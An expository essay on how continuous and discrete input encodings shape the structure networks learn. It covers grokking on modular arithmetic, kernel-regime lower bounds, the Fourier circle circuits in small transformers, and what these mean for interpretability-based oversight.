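# Continuous and discrete input encodings, and what they mean for overseeing what neural networks learn

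## Input encodings, learned structure and the question

A neural network does arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so its inputs must first be converted into vectors. The rule for this conversion is called the input encoding. The choice of encoding looks obvious for a blood-pressure reading, which is already a number, but less obvious for a word. Language models use a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, called tokens, and treat each token as an arbitrary symbol. A quantity can be encoded as either a number or a symbol. If 7 is encoded as a symbol, nothing in the encoding connects it with 8.

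The choice of encoding matters to people who study the insides of trained networks. In several small networks that receive numbers as symbols, researchers have found that training arranges those numbers in tidy geometric patterns, which help explain how the networks get their answers. Many networks outside language receive quantities as real numbers instead, and it is an open question whether they need to learn any structure that is as easy to interpret.

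### The number 7 in five codes

In arithmetic modulo 97, counting wraps around from 96 to 0, as the hours do on a clock. The table shows five ways to encode the number 7 as input to a network.

| Code | What the network receives for 7 | How 7 relates to 8 before training |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot vector | 97 entries: a 1 in the place reserved for 7 and 0 elsewhere | As far from 8 as from every other number |
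| Token with an embedding | A vector from a learned list, usually random at the start | No relation beyond chance |
| Bin | The token for the interval that contains 7 | Identical if they share a bin, otherwise unrelated |
| Scalar | The number 7, often rescaled | One unit apart, with 7 the smaller |
| Point on a circle | The coordinates (0.899, 0.438) | One step of 3.7 degrees around the circle |

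Discrete encodings, such as one-hot vectors, tokens and bins, give each item its own symbol without showing which items are alike. Continuous encodings, such as scalars and points on a circle, give nearby values nearby codes.

One-hot vectors and tokens are more alike than the table suggests. The first layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. If the input is the one-hot vector for 7, the column of W for 7 is multiplied by 1 and every other column by 0, so the product is the column for 7. Since the network learns the values in that column, a one-hot input has a learned embedding too. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network for addition modulo 67 that picks out the columns for its two inputs and adds them together. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj,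 AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the first weight matrix acts as an embedding table, the learned list of vectors, one per token, that a language model keeps explicitly.

The equivalence covers what the network can compute, but not how training goes. Pearce and colleagues found that their network failed to generalize when they trained its input and output weights each as a single matrix. They had to write at least one of the two as a product of an embedding table and a further projection, even though a single matrix can express everything the product can.

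The lookup also affects how evidence about one number spreads to others. AlquBoj and colleagues point out that in a discrete code, the training error adjusts a token's vector only when that token appears in the current batch of examples. An example about 7 therefore leaves the vector for 8 unchanged unless 8 also appears in the batch. (Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, still acts on every vector.) With a scalar input, one column of weights, w, serves every number. Because 7 enters the network as 7w and 8 as 8w, adjusting w after an example about 7 also changes the response to 8.

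Binning turns a continuous quantity into a token. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model of planetary motion whose designers cut each coordinate axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units, into 7,000 equal intervals and assigned each interval a random vector of 768 numbers. A planet at x = 7.00 falls into bin 3,990 and a planet at x = 7.02 into bin 3,991, so the untrained network receives unrelated vectors for two almost identical positions. Positions within the same bin get the same vector, so the encoding loses any difference between them.

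A scalar encoding has order and distance built in. Whether that is useful depends on what is being encoded. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends scalar inputs for prices and temperatures, where nearby values should be treated similarly, and one-hot vectors for words, whose position in the vocabulary means nothing. Language models can also use scalar encodings. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes two schemes, xVal and FoNE. xVal multiplies a single learned vector for "number" by the value, while FoNE represents the value as a set of sines and cosines.

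A scalar code can also contain the wrong relation. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers 96 and 0 are neighbors, but a scalar code puts them at opposite ends of a line. A circular code fixes this by placing each number k at the angle 360k/97 degrees, so the step from 96 to 0 is as short as the step from 7 to 8. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (Kam, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) uses this code because it turns addition modulo a prime into multiplication of complex numbers. For example, multiplying the point for 7 by the point for 8 gives the point for 15. The encoding therefore contains much of the arithmetic as well as the nearness of 7 and 8.

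### Learned structure and structure given by the encoding

Structure given by the encoding means the relations between items that the input vectors express before any training. Learned structure is an internal representation of a variable or relation that was not directly readable from the input. The network must also use this representation to produce its output.

A toy model from Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, illustrates both conditions. Their network learns ordinary addition from symbols. It looks up a vector E for each of the two numbers, adds the two vectors, and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose the training data included 6 + 8, which the decoder gets right, but not 5 + 9. If training has arranged the vectors so that E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same sum for both pairs, so it must answer 14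 for the new pair too. Liu and colleagues call this equality a parallelogram, after the figure the four points form, and they score a set of vectors by the share of possible parallelograms it contains. Random vectors score 0 almost surely, and vectors spaced evenly along a line, Eₖ = a + kb, score 1. The accuracy they predicted from the arrangement of the vectors closely matched the accuracy the networks reached.

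That counts as learned structure because the vectors began at random, training arranged them in a line, and the answers to unseen sums depend on that arrangement.

If the same network receives its numbers as scalars, the vector for k is k times w, and 5w + 9w equals 6w + 8w for any w, so the untrained network scores a perfect 1. The geometry is the same as in the trained symbolic network, but here it is not evidence of learning because it comes from the encoding. Anyone who reports structure in a network with continuous inputs should therefore compare it with the structure in the raw inputs or in the same network before training.

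Learned relations between number symbols also appear outside toy models. The language model families Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 give every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered the integer from its learned vector with near-perfect accuracy in almost all the models they tried. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the vectors of every trained language model they examined. The same periodic pattern appears in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, so they warn that a visible pattern is weak evidence that a network has organized numbers in a way it can use. This warning bears on the second condition.

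### Grokking

Much of the evidence on discrete inputs comes from a phenomenon that Power, Burda and colleagues first described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in the blanks of an operation table. Each entry in the table was an equation of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, and every element was a separate token. The network saw some of the equations in training and had to complete the rest.

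In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-out half until 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on that half then climbed, and came close to perfect at nearly a million steps. Such generalization to unseen examples, long after a network has fitted its training examples, is called grokking.

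The symbols in these tables carry no numerical meaning, so, as Power and colleagues point out, multiplication modulo a prime p (leaving out zero) and addition modulo p − 1 are the same task for such a network. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Replacing each number with its exponent, from 0 to 5, turns multiplication modulo 7 into addition modulo 6. The product 2 × 6 is 12, or 5 modulo 7; the exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, and their sum, 5, is the exponent of 5. For a network that receives arbitrary symbols, the two tables differ only in their labels, and it has to derive anything it represents about the numbers from the equations.

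When Power and colleagues plotted the output-layer vectors of networks that had generalized, some of the plots showed the numbers of modular addition arranged around a circle, the geometry that known solutions to this task use. Liu and colleagues later observed that the input embeddings of a transformer learning modular addition became ordered when the network began to generalize. Grokking became a favorite test bed for research on learned structure because of such findings. The network generalizes long after it fits its training data, so researchers can inspect it before and after it generalizes.

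The link has limits. Pearce and colleagues stress that grokking disappears when the network's size, the amount of data or the strength of weight decay changes enough. They also trained a small network that began to generalize and then switched to memorizing while its embeddings were periodic, so regular structure in the embeddings does not guarantee that a network has found the general rule.

### Three ways of looking inside

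Researchers who inspect networks work mostly with activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. Three tools are common in this research.

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. For a continuous quantity, the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the prediction explains. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average scores 0. Kadlčík and colleagues used linear and nonlinear probes on their number vectors. They tested each probe on numbers left out of its training, and checked that it failed on random and shuffled vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

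Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing in advance which quantity to look for. It is a second, small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the motive is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while the learned directions tend to be easier to interpret. Training rewards both accurate reconstruction and the use of few directions. A person or another model then examines the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and proposes a label for it.

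Causal interventions test whether a proposed explanation is right. The experimenter changes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, if part of an adding network is thought to hold the first number, the experimenter can record that part's activation while the network computes 7 + 20, then insert it while the network computes 30 + 20. If the explanation is correct, the answer should change from 50 to 27. Deleting an activation is a cruder version of the same test. Kadlčík and colleagues intervened on the embeddings of four number tokens that their probe misread in a Llama model. When they shifted these vectors toward the pattern of the other numbers, the model's error rate on additions with those four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The effect is modest and covers few tokens, but it is evidence that the model uses the pattern,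 which a probe alone could not provide.

### The claim in two strengths

The idea that continuous inputs spare a network the work of building structure comes in a weak form and a strong one.

The weak form of the claim is that continuous inputs remove the need to learn how input values relate to one another. Liu and colleagues write that, with continuous coordinates for planetary positions, the spatial map is "by default contained in the input". This is close to true by construction, as the scalar version of the addition network showed. But an encoding supplies a particular relation, and the weak form holds when that relation matches the one the task needs. The two may differ, as when a scalar places 96 far from 0 but the task needs them close together.

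The strong form, that continuous inputs remove the need for any interpretable internal structure, has a real argument behind it. Suppose a network has to add 7 and 20 without having seen that pair. With one-hot inputs, the most similar training examples are the pairs that share one number with it, such as 7 + 3 and 55 + 20. These are all equally similar, and their answers are scattered over the whole range, so the network needs a better method than relying on similarity. With real-valued inputs and a smooth task, the nearest training examples usually have nearly the right answer. A network could then do well by combining their answers using a fixed measure of similarity, without learning new features. Theorists call this mode of training the kernel regime, and it would leave little inside the network to interpret.

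But the strong form claims much more than the weak one. The sun's pull on a planet depends on the distance between them, which is the square root of x² + y² when x and y are measured from the sun. A linear readout of continuous coordinates can recover x and y but not the distance, so a network that relied on the distance would have to compute it, however smooth its inputs. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks compute such quantities or do without them. One clear case would refute the strong form as a general rule. It would need a network with continuous inputs and an internal quantity that can't be read directly from them, and intervening on that quantity would have to change the output as predicted.

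Researchers who replace input tokens with real numbers often also change the output from choosing a token to predicting a value, which confounds the experiment. The planetary comparison that Liu and colleagues discuss makes both changes. An internal difference between the two networks could come from either change or from the task itself.

The difference between the two forms has practical consequences for oversight. Behavioral tests cover a finite set of inputs, and Barez and colleagues argue that some assurances require examining the mechanism, such as assurance that a capability is absent or that good behavior will hold beyond the tested cases. But an inspection tool can find intermediate concepts only if the network has formed them. If the strong form is right, an overseer who inspects a medical risk model may find only the patient's measurements and a smooth curve fitted through them,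 with no intermediate concept to check. If only the weak form is right, there may be plenty to find in the quantities the network computes from its inputs, rather than in a map of the inputs themselves. A probe for the patient's age would then be a poor test of what the network has learned, because a network that receives age as a number can pass it before training begins.

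## Why discrete symbols make a network learn how they are related

The example of 7 + 20 suggested that resemblance to training examples is a poor guide when numbers are encoded as arbitrary symbols. Counting the training examples for modular addition shows how completely it fails.

### Working out 3 + 5 by resemblance

Suppose a network has to add 3 and 5 modulo 97 without having seen that pair. With one-hot inputs, it receives 194 entries, 97 for each number. The inner product of two input vectors, the usual measure of their overlap, is the number of operands the pairs share in the same position. Their squared distance is 4 minus twice this number, so it gives the same information. The pairs (3, 6) and (3, 90) are therefore equally similar to (3, 5). Even (5, 3) has no overlap with (3, 5), because the first and second numbers have separate entries.

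In the most favorable case, the training set contains all 9,408 pairs other than (3, 5). Of these, 192 share one operand with (3, 5), with 96 beginning with 3 and 96 ending with 5. None of them has the answer 8, since 3 + b equals 8 only when b is 5, and a + 5 equals 8 only when a is 3. Each group produces every other answer exactly once, so the examples most similar to (3, 5) include each wrong answer twice and never include the right one.

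The other 9,216 pairs share no operand with (3, 5) and are all equally dissimilar to it. Among them, 96 have the answer 8 and 95 have each of the other answers. If a pair with one shared operand counts as s votes for its answer and a pair with none counts as t, then 8 receives 96t votes and every other answer receives 95t + 2s. Any sensible measure of similarity makes s larger than t, so the right answer gets the fewest votes.

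With scalar inputs, (3, 5) is a point on a plane, and its neighbors help predict its answer. The four closest pairs are (3, 4) and (2, 5), which give 7, and (3, 6) and (4, 5), which give 9, so their average is 8. Slightly farther away, (2, 6) and (4, 4) both give 8. A network that outputs a number can work out the answer from these neighbors without learning anything about how numbers are related, at least away from the point where the sums wrap around. The numerical output also matters, because if the answers were labels, a vote among the four closest pairs would favor 7 and 9.

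### From the example to a theorem

Voting is a crude way to use similarity, but *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large class of more sophisticated methods also fails unless the training set covers a fixed share of the whole table.

Their theorem concerns kernel methods. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two inputs. A kernel method chooses its kernel before it sees any data, and its prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum over the n training examples:

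λ₁K(x, x₁) + λ₂K(x, x₂) + … + λₙK(x, xₙ)

Training sets the weights λ, which can be negative, so the method can do much more than count votes, but it can't change what counts as similar.

Many neural networks behave like kernel methods early in training. Two inputs count as similar for a network if a small change to its weights that alters the output for one also alters the output for the other. Formally, the kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs, and it is called the neural tangent kernel. In a wide network with a typical random initialization, the weights at first move so little that these similarities hardly change. The network is in the kernel regime for as long as this lasts.

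The theorem also requires the learning procedure to be permutation-equivariant, which means that the symbols' names don't affect how it learns. If the labels 4 and 90 are swapped throughout the data, the procedure gives the same predictions with those labels swapped. The first operand, the second operand and the answer may each have their own relabeling. Gradient descent on one-hot inputs has this property because relabeling only reorders the columns of the first weight matrix, and those columns start as independent random draws from one distribution, so every order is equally likely. Mohamadi and colleagues prove this for a two-layer network that squares its hidden values. They extend it to the Adam optimizer and, with small modifications, to transformers that share one embedding table between the operands.

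The theorem shows that there is a constant C, the same for every modulus p, such that any permutation-equivariant kernel method trained on fewer than Cp² of the p² possible pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. A network in the kernel regime must therefore train on at least a constant fraction of the pairs to get its error below this bound, however large p is.

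The proof is easiest to follow for a version of the task in which the network receives one of N = p³ triples (a, b, c) and outputs whether a + b = c. Because the training procedure does not depend on how the symbols are named, its average error on real addition equals its average error over all scrambled versions of addition, which are made by shuffling the labels of a, b and c. So it is enough to show that no kernel method can achieve a low average error over the scrambled versions.

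That follows from counting dimensions. A function on N triples is a point in a space of N dimensions. Once the n training inputs are fixed, every prediction the method can make is a combination of the same n functions K(·, xᵢ), so the predictions fill at most n of the N dimensions. The scrambled tables, by contrast, spread almost evenly over the whole space. On average, an n-dimensional slice can capture only about n/N of them. The exact bound on the share of the error that remains is

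1 − 1/p − (n/N)e^(2/(p−1))

The 1/p is the fraction of all triples that are true, which any method can get right. For p = 97, the bound stays above one half until the training set holds about 48% of all triples. The result extends to the usual task of choosing an answer for each pair if we treat each pair as p triples.

The theorem bounds squared error, not the number of wrong answers. This matters in practice because a network could be far from the target values and still give the right answer the highest score every time. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that a similar bound holds for accuracy. Their use of symmetry also applies to other problems. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) derives lower bounds for learning a fixed function with three kinds of algorithm, including kernel methods, that respect a symmetry of the data.

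### What a network gains by changing its features

The theorem no longer applies if training changes the network's similarity measure, as feature learning does. Mohamadi and colleagues show that networks that fit their training data while keeping every weight small can generalize from far fewer examples. About p² of the p³ triples suffice, or about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove that such networks exist and generalize, but their evidence that gradient descent finds them is experimental.

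The saving is modest for the small moduli that researchers usually study. The experiments with pairs used 2p^(5/3) examples, which is about 44% of the table for p = 97. For p = 997 it would be 20%, and the share keeps shrinking as p grows, unlike the share a kernel method needs.

This also suggests an explanation for grokking. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a moderately wide network can fit the training triples perfectly without leaving the kernel regime, where it can't generalize. They also tracked the tangent kernel during training in two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer. The kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. When they started the two-layer networks with much smaller weights, the delay between fitting and generalizing shrank or disappeared. Smaller weights must grow substantially before the network can fit anything,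 so it leaves the kernel regime sooner, though training is slower overall.

Building the right relation into the network reduces the need for data further. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, replaced the usual activation function with a sine. Two hidden units are then enough to add any fixed number of operands exactly, and about p examples suffice for any constant-width sine network that fits its training data. That is close to the fewest possible for a learner that treats the answer labels as arbitrary names. The inputs are still one-hot, but the designer has built the task's periodicity into the activation function.

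Feature learning doesn't require a neural network. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) studies a kernel method that revises its own kernel. The method fits the data, measures which input directions its predictions are most sensitive to, gives those directions more weight in the kernel, and repeats. Trained on one-hot inputs from a random half of the table modulo 61, it reached 100% accuracy on the other half. The matrix that defines the revised kernel consisted of blocks in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place. An entry for two symbols therefore depends only on how far apart they are around the cycle, which the one-hot inputs don't encode.

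In the same study, whether the method learned the relations depended on which pairs it was trained on. When Tomàs and colleagues trained on every pair except the doubles, such as 4 + 4, and tested on the doubles, accuracy was 0%. When they also removed one random pair from the training set, accuracy with one of their two kernels rose to 98%. Without the doubles, every training pair (a, b) has its mirror image (b, a) in the set, and this symmetry somehow prevents the method from generalizing. Removing pairs together with their mirror images never helped.

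A training set that lacks only 3 + 5 has the same flaw, since replacing each pair (a, b) with (b − 2, a + 2) leaves it unchanged. As expected, the method got a single held-out pair wrong. So the relations a learner finds depend on both the task and regularities in its training sample.

### How answers turn into geometry

The theorem does not show how training on answers could arrange the symbols. Liu and colleagues' toy addition network provides a possible mechanism, which reverses their parallelogram argument. If both 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 are in the training data, the decoder has to output 14 for each. If the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, E₅ + E₉ must then equal E₆ + E₈.

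Each pair of training sums with the same answer gives one such equation for the vectors. When there are only a few equations, many arrangements satisfy them, and most give wrong answers to unseen sums. With enough equations, only evenly spaced points on a line satisfy them all. For ten numbers, which make 55 different sums, Liu and colleagues calculated that this happens when around 40% of the sums are used for training. The time their networks took to reach an orderly arrangement changed sharply at about the same fraction.

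Even with plenty of data, the network may not solve the equations. If the decoder learns much faster than the embeddings, it can fit the training sums while the vectors are still disordered, and the network then memorizes the sums. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates and weight decay on the same task and observed prompt generalization, grokking, memorization, and failure to fit even the training data. A network given discrete symbols therefore has to learn how they are related to generalize from limited data, but it won't necessarily do so.

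### The circles inside a trained transformer

For modular addition, the matching arrangement is a circle. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how a one-layer transformer uses such circles. They trained the network with one-hot inputs on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. The network fitted the training pairs quickly and generalized after about 10,000 passes through them.

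The embedding table places each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle once in order. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of the circle, or 44.6 degrees. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The attention layer and the layer after it then combine the two operands by multiplying their sines and cosines:

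cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

This adds the two angles. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 3 is at 133.8 degrees and 5 is at 223.0 degrees. Their sum is 356.8 degrees, the position of 8. The wrap-around needs no separate step, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

The readout gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. If the correct answer is 8, for example, 16 lies only 3.2 degrees away at frequency 14 and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, however, 8 and 16 are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so 16 scores −0.99. The network adds the scores from its five circles. If they had equal weight, 8 would score 5 and 16 would score 1.4.

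Several measurements fit this account. The final map from hidden units to answers consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in a single frequency explains over 85% of the unit's variance. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variance in the network's output.

Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network to test whether it uses these patterns. Before any intervention, the network's loss, a measure of its error, was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 4.7 for guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

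| Intervention on the trained network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten sine and cosine directions of the hidden layer | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key-frequency components of the output scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss significantly, but deleting any other frequency did no harm. The circles therefore meet both conditions for learned structure, because the one-hot code did not contain them and the output depends on them.

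Nanda and colleagues also used the interventions to track how the circles formed. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it built the circular mechanism, but its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Weight decay then removed what remained of the memorized solution, and performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved during this stage. Without weight decay or some other regularization, their networks did not grok.

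### Freezing the embedding table

If the arrangement of the symbols matters, preventing it should prevent generalization. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (Salah and Yevick, 2025) tested this with addition modulo 53. The network looks up an embedding vector for each operand, joins the two end to end, and passes them to a hidden layer of 256 units. During normal training on half the table, Salah and Yevick measured the similarity between every pair of embedding vectors. The table of similarities looked random at first. Diagonal bands appeared in it about when the network had fitted its training pairs, before its test accuracy began to rise. The bands mean that the similarity of two symbols depends on the difference between the numbers they represent.

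When Salah and Yevick froze the embedding table at its random starting values, the bands never appeared and grokking was suppressed. We would expect this if generalization depends on organizing the symbols. But they report the result in one sentence, without accuracy figures or the length of training, so it is weak support by itself.

The frozen run is also hard to interpret. The layer after the frozen table could still learn, and with enough dimensions it could in principle have arranged the symbols itself. The networks of Mohamadi and colleagues have no separate embedding table, only a trainable first layer, and they generalize. The frozen run may therefore be better evidence of what training finds than of what the network could represent. Pearce and colleagues' failure to get generalization from single weight matrices suggests the same thing.

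In another run, Salah and Yevick started all the embedding vectors at the same value, so that the table initially did not distinguish the symbols, and the network still learned. The random starting values are evidently not the source of the structure.

### Whether different networks find the same circuit

The same circles also appear in other networks. *Assign and Add* (2026) finds a hidden unit that almost perfectly matches the theoretical pattern for frequency 11 in a model trained on a more complex arithmetic task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the finding to related operations, such as adding pairs of numbers where the first numbers are added modulo 3 and the second modulo 5. Each hidden unit again ends up with a single frequency. Those networks were trained on the complete table, so the pattern can form even when no entries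 are held out from training.

Researchers disagree more about how networks combine the two operands. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that the method depends on the architecture. According to them, transformers with ordinary, learnable attention add the angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, while transformers with fixed, uniform attention add the two points on the circle as vectors. They called the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza. The vector sum points halfway between the two angles (or directly opposite), and its length depends on how far apart they are. If two similar networks could learn such different circuits from the same data, an explanation of one network would be unlikely to apply to another.

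Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute this. They analysed all the hidden units that share a frequency as a group, including those in two of Zhong and colleagues' published models. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, the first layer's inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that vector addition produces. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. In a comparison of 703 trained models, the two kinds of transformer were almost indistinguishable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks.

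They did find a different shape in networks that join the two embedding vectors end to end. The first layer of these networks forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. But adding coordinates together flattens the torus into the disc, and the outputs of all the networks come close to a circle of answers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks share one family of representations. Their study covers only modular addition, so it provides little evidence about whether larger networks trained on other tasks also share representations.

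If the first layer only adds cosines, the activation function can do the multiplication. Squaring cos(x) + cos(y) produces the term 2cos(x)cos(y), which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y), and the network needs cos(x + y). The hidden units have different phases, meaning that their waves start at different points. When the readout weights match these phases, the cos(x + y) terms add up across units and the other terms cancel.

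*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that this also works with ReLU, a common activation that sets negative values to zero. With random phases, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the network gets wider. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that trained networks do spread their phases evenly within each frequency. These networks also still work perfectly when the experimenter replaces ReLU with any of many other activations after training. So the disagreement over Clocks and Pizzas is about how the network gets from two circles to their sum, and the network uses circles and frequencies in either case.

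### Where the argument stops

The symmetry argument applies only to symbols that start out interchangeable. These include one-hot vectors, randomly initialized tokens, and bins with random vectors, such as those for the planetary coordinates that Liu, Sanborn and colleagues analyzed. The theorem does not apply to scalars, because relabeling them changes the learning problem. For example, swapping the labels 4 and 90 in a scalar code puts 4 far from 5. The theorem also does not cover a language model that has finished pretraining, because its number tokens already have organized vectors.

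The argument also requires a task whose answer depends on how the symbols are related. Suppose the network only has to decide whether the first number is greater than 48. Every training pair that begins with 3 then has the same answer as (3, 5), so the network can answer (3, 5) correctly from its resemblance to those pairs. It can do this task by learning one fact about each symbol, without learning how the symbols are related.

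Ordinary addition with a numerical output is a less obvious exception. A method that assigns a separate contribution to each operand can use 3 + 4 = 7, 2 + 5 = 7 and 2 + 4 = 6 to work out that 3 + 5 is 7 + 7 − 6, or 8. A fixed kernel on one-hot inputs can do this, and roughly 2p well-chosen examples are enough for the whole table. This shortcut doesn't work for modular addition with labels for answers. That makes the modular task an unusually demanding test, so results from it may exaggerate how often discrete inputs force a network to learn relations.

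The theorem also doesn't establish whether the learned features will be easy to interpret. It rules out generalizing from a small share of the table with a fixed similarity measure, at least as judged by squared error, but a network could learn features that no one can read and still be consistent with it. The circles were found in experiments on a task that happens to have a neat mathematical solution. The theorem doesn't apply to scalar inputs, so it can't show that a network that receives numbers will learn no structure.

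## What happens when the same arithmetic is given as numbers

The most useful experiments on how networks learn from numbers given as numbers keep the arithmetic the same and change the input code. Some codes remove the long delay of grokking. That delay might be the time a network needs to build internal structure, but finding out whether a network without a delay has built any requires a separate check, because accuracy does not measure internal structure.

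### Raw integers and an embedding table

AlquBoj and colleagues trained two versions of a small two-layer network on addition and multiplication modulo 97. One version receives four numbers: the first operand, a code for the operation, the second operand and a code for the equals sign. The operands are given as raw integers. The other version looks up each of the four entries in a learned embedding table and receives four vectors of 128 numbers. Both versions choose their answer from the same 97 labels.

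| Input | Addition modulo 97 | Multiplication modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw integers | Generalizes while it fits the training pairs | Does not generalize |
| Embedding table | Generalizes after a delay | Generalizes after a delay |

(AlquBoj and colleagues' discussion mentions a delay only for multiplication, but the caption to their accuracy curves describes one for both tasks.)

They explain the failure on multiplication by pointing out that its answers are not linearly separable, meaning that straight boundaries can't divide the pairs by answer. But the answers to modular addition aren't linearly separable either. The pairs whose answer is 8 lie on two parallel lines, a + b = 8 and a + b = 105, with pairs for every other answer in between.

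A better explanation is that the answer to an addition depends only on a + b, which the first layer can compute from the raw integers by weighting them equally. The rest of the network then only has to assign the 193 possible sums to 97 labels, and most of those sums occur many times in the training data. Multiplication has no such shortcut, because pairs that are neighbors in the raw-integer code can have unrelated answers. Going from 60 × 50 to 61 × 50 changes the answer from 90 to 43, and the pairs whose answer is 8 are scattered over the whole grid.

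The embedding table also raises the number of inputs from 4 to 512, so some of the difference on multiplication could come from the larger network.

### Turning multiplication into addition

Modular multiplication looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order. Modulo 7, for example, multiplying 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 by 3 gives 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. This irregularity disappears if we write each number as a power of 3 and order the numbers by exponent, because multiplying numbers modulo 7 adds their exponents modulo 6.

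| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Three times the number, modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Exponent of that product | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

In this order, multiplying by 3 moves each number one place to the right, and the last number moves to the start. Multiplying by 6, whose exponent is 3, moves each number three places.

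The same relabeling works modulo 97 if we leave out zero, which is not a power of any other number. If the raw-integer network received the exponents, from 0 to 95, instead of the numbers themselves, its training data for multiplication would be the data for addition modulo 96 with the output labels renamed. Renaming the labels doesn't affect learning, so the network should learn multiplication about as easily as it learned addition. AlquBoj and colleagues did not run this version, but the prediction rests almost entirely on the equivalence of the two tasks.

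Raw integers and exponents are both continuous codes with evenly spaced values, but multiplication fails with raw integers and should succeed with exponents. Success therefore depends on whether the distances in the code fit the task. An embedding table removes the need to choose a code, since training can arrange its vectors in whichever order works, but training then has to find that order.

### Why an embedding table might be slow

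AlquBoj and colleagues propose two causes for the delay, rare updates and bilinear coupling.

Rare updates follow from the lookup, since a token's vector learns only from batches that contain the token but decays at every step. If a token appears in a batch with probability p, the expected change in its vector e is

−ηλe − ηp × (gradient of the error)

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. A token with a small p therefore decays as fast as any other but learns more slowly. In a batch of 64 random pairs, any given number modulo 97 is missing about 27% of the time. In a batch of 512 it is almost never missing.

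The experiments fit this. Networks trained in small batches generalized faster when the numbers were spread evenly over the training set, though the advantage faded as the batch size grew to 512 and beyond. When AlquBoj and colleagues skewed the training set so that some numbers were rare, the networks fitted their training pairs but generalized poorly.

Bilinear coupling arises because the network multiplies vectors from the embedding table by the first layer's weights. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other, so poor values in either one slow the learning of the other. The simplest example is a network that has to make e × w equal 1. If e and w both start at zero, both gradients are zero whatever the error, so training can't begin. If they start near zero, training begins very slowly. To compensate, AlquBoj and colleagues gave the embedding table ten times the learning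 rate of the other weights, and the networks generalized sooner on all four of their arithmetic tasks.

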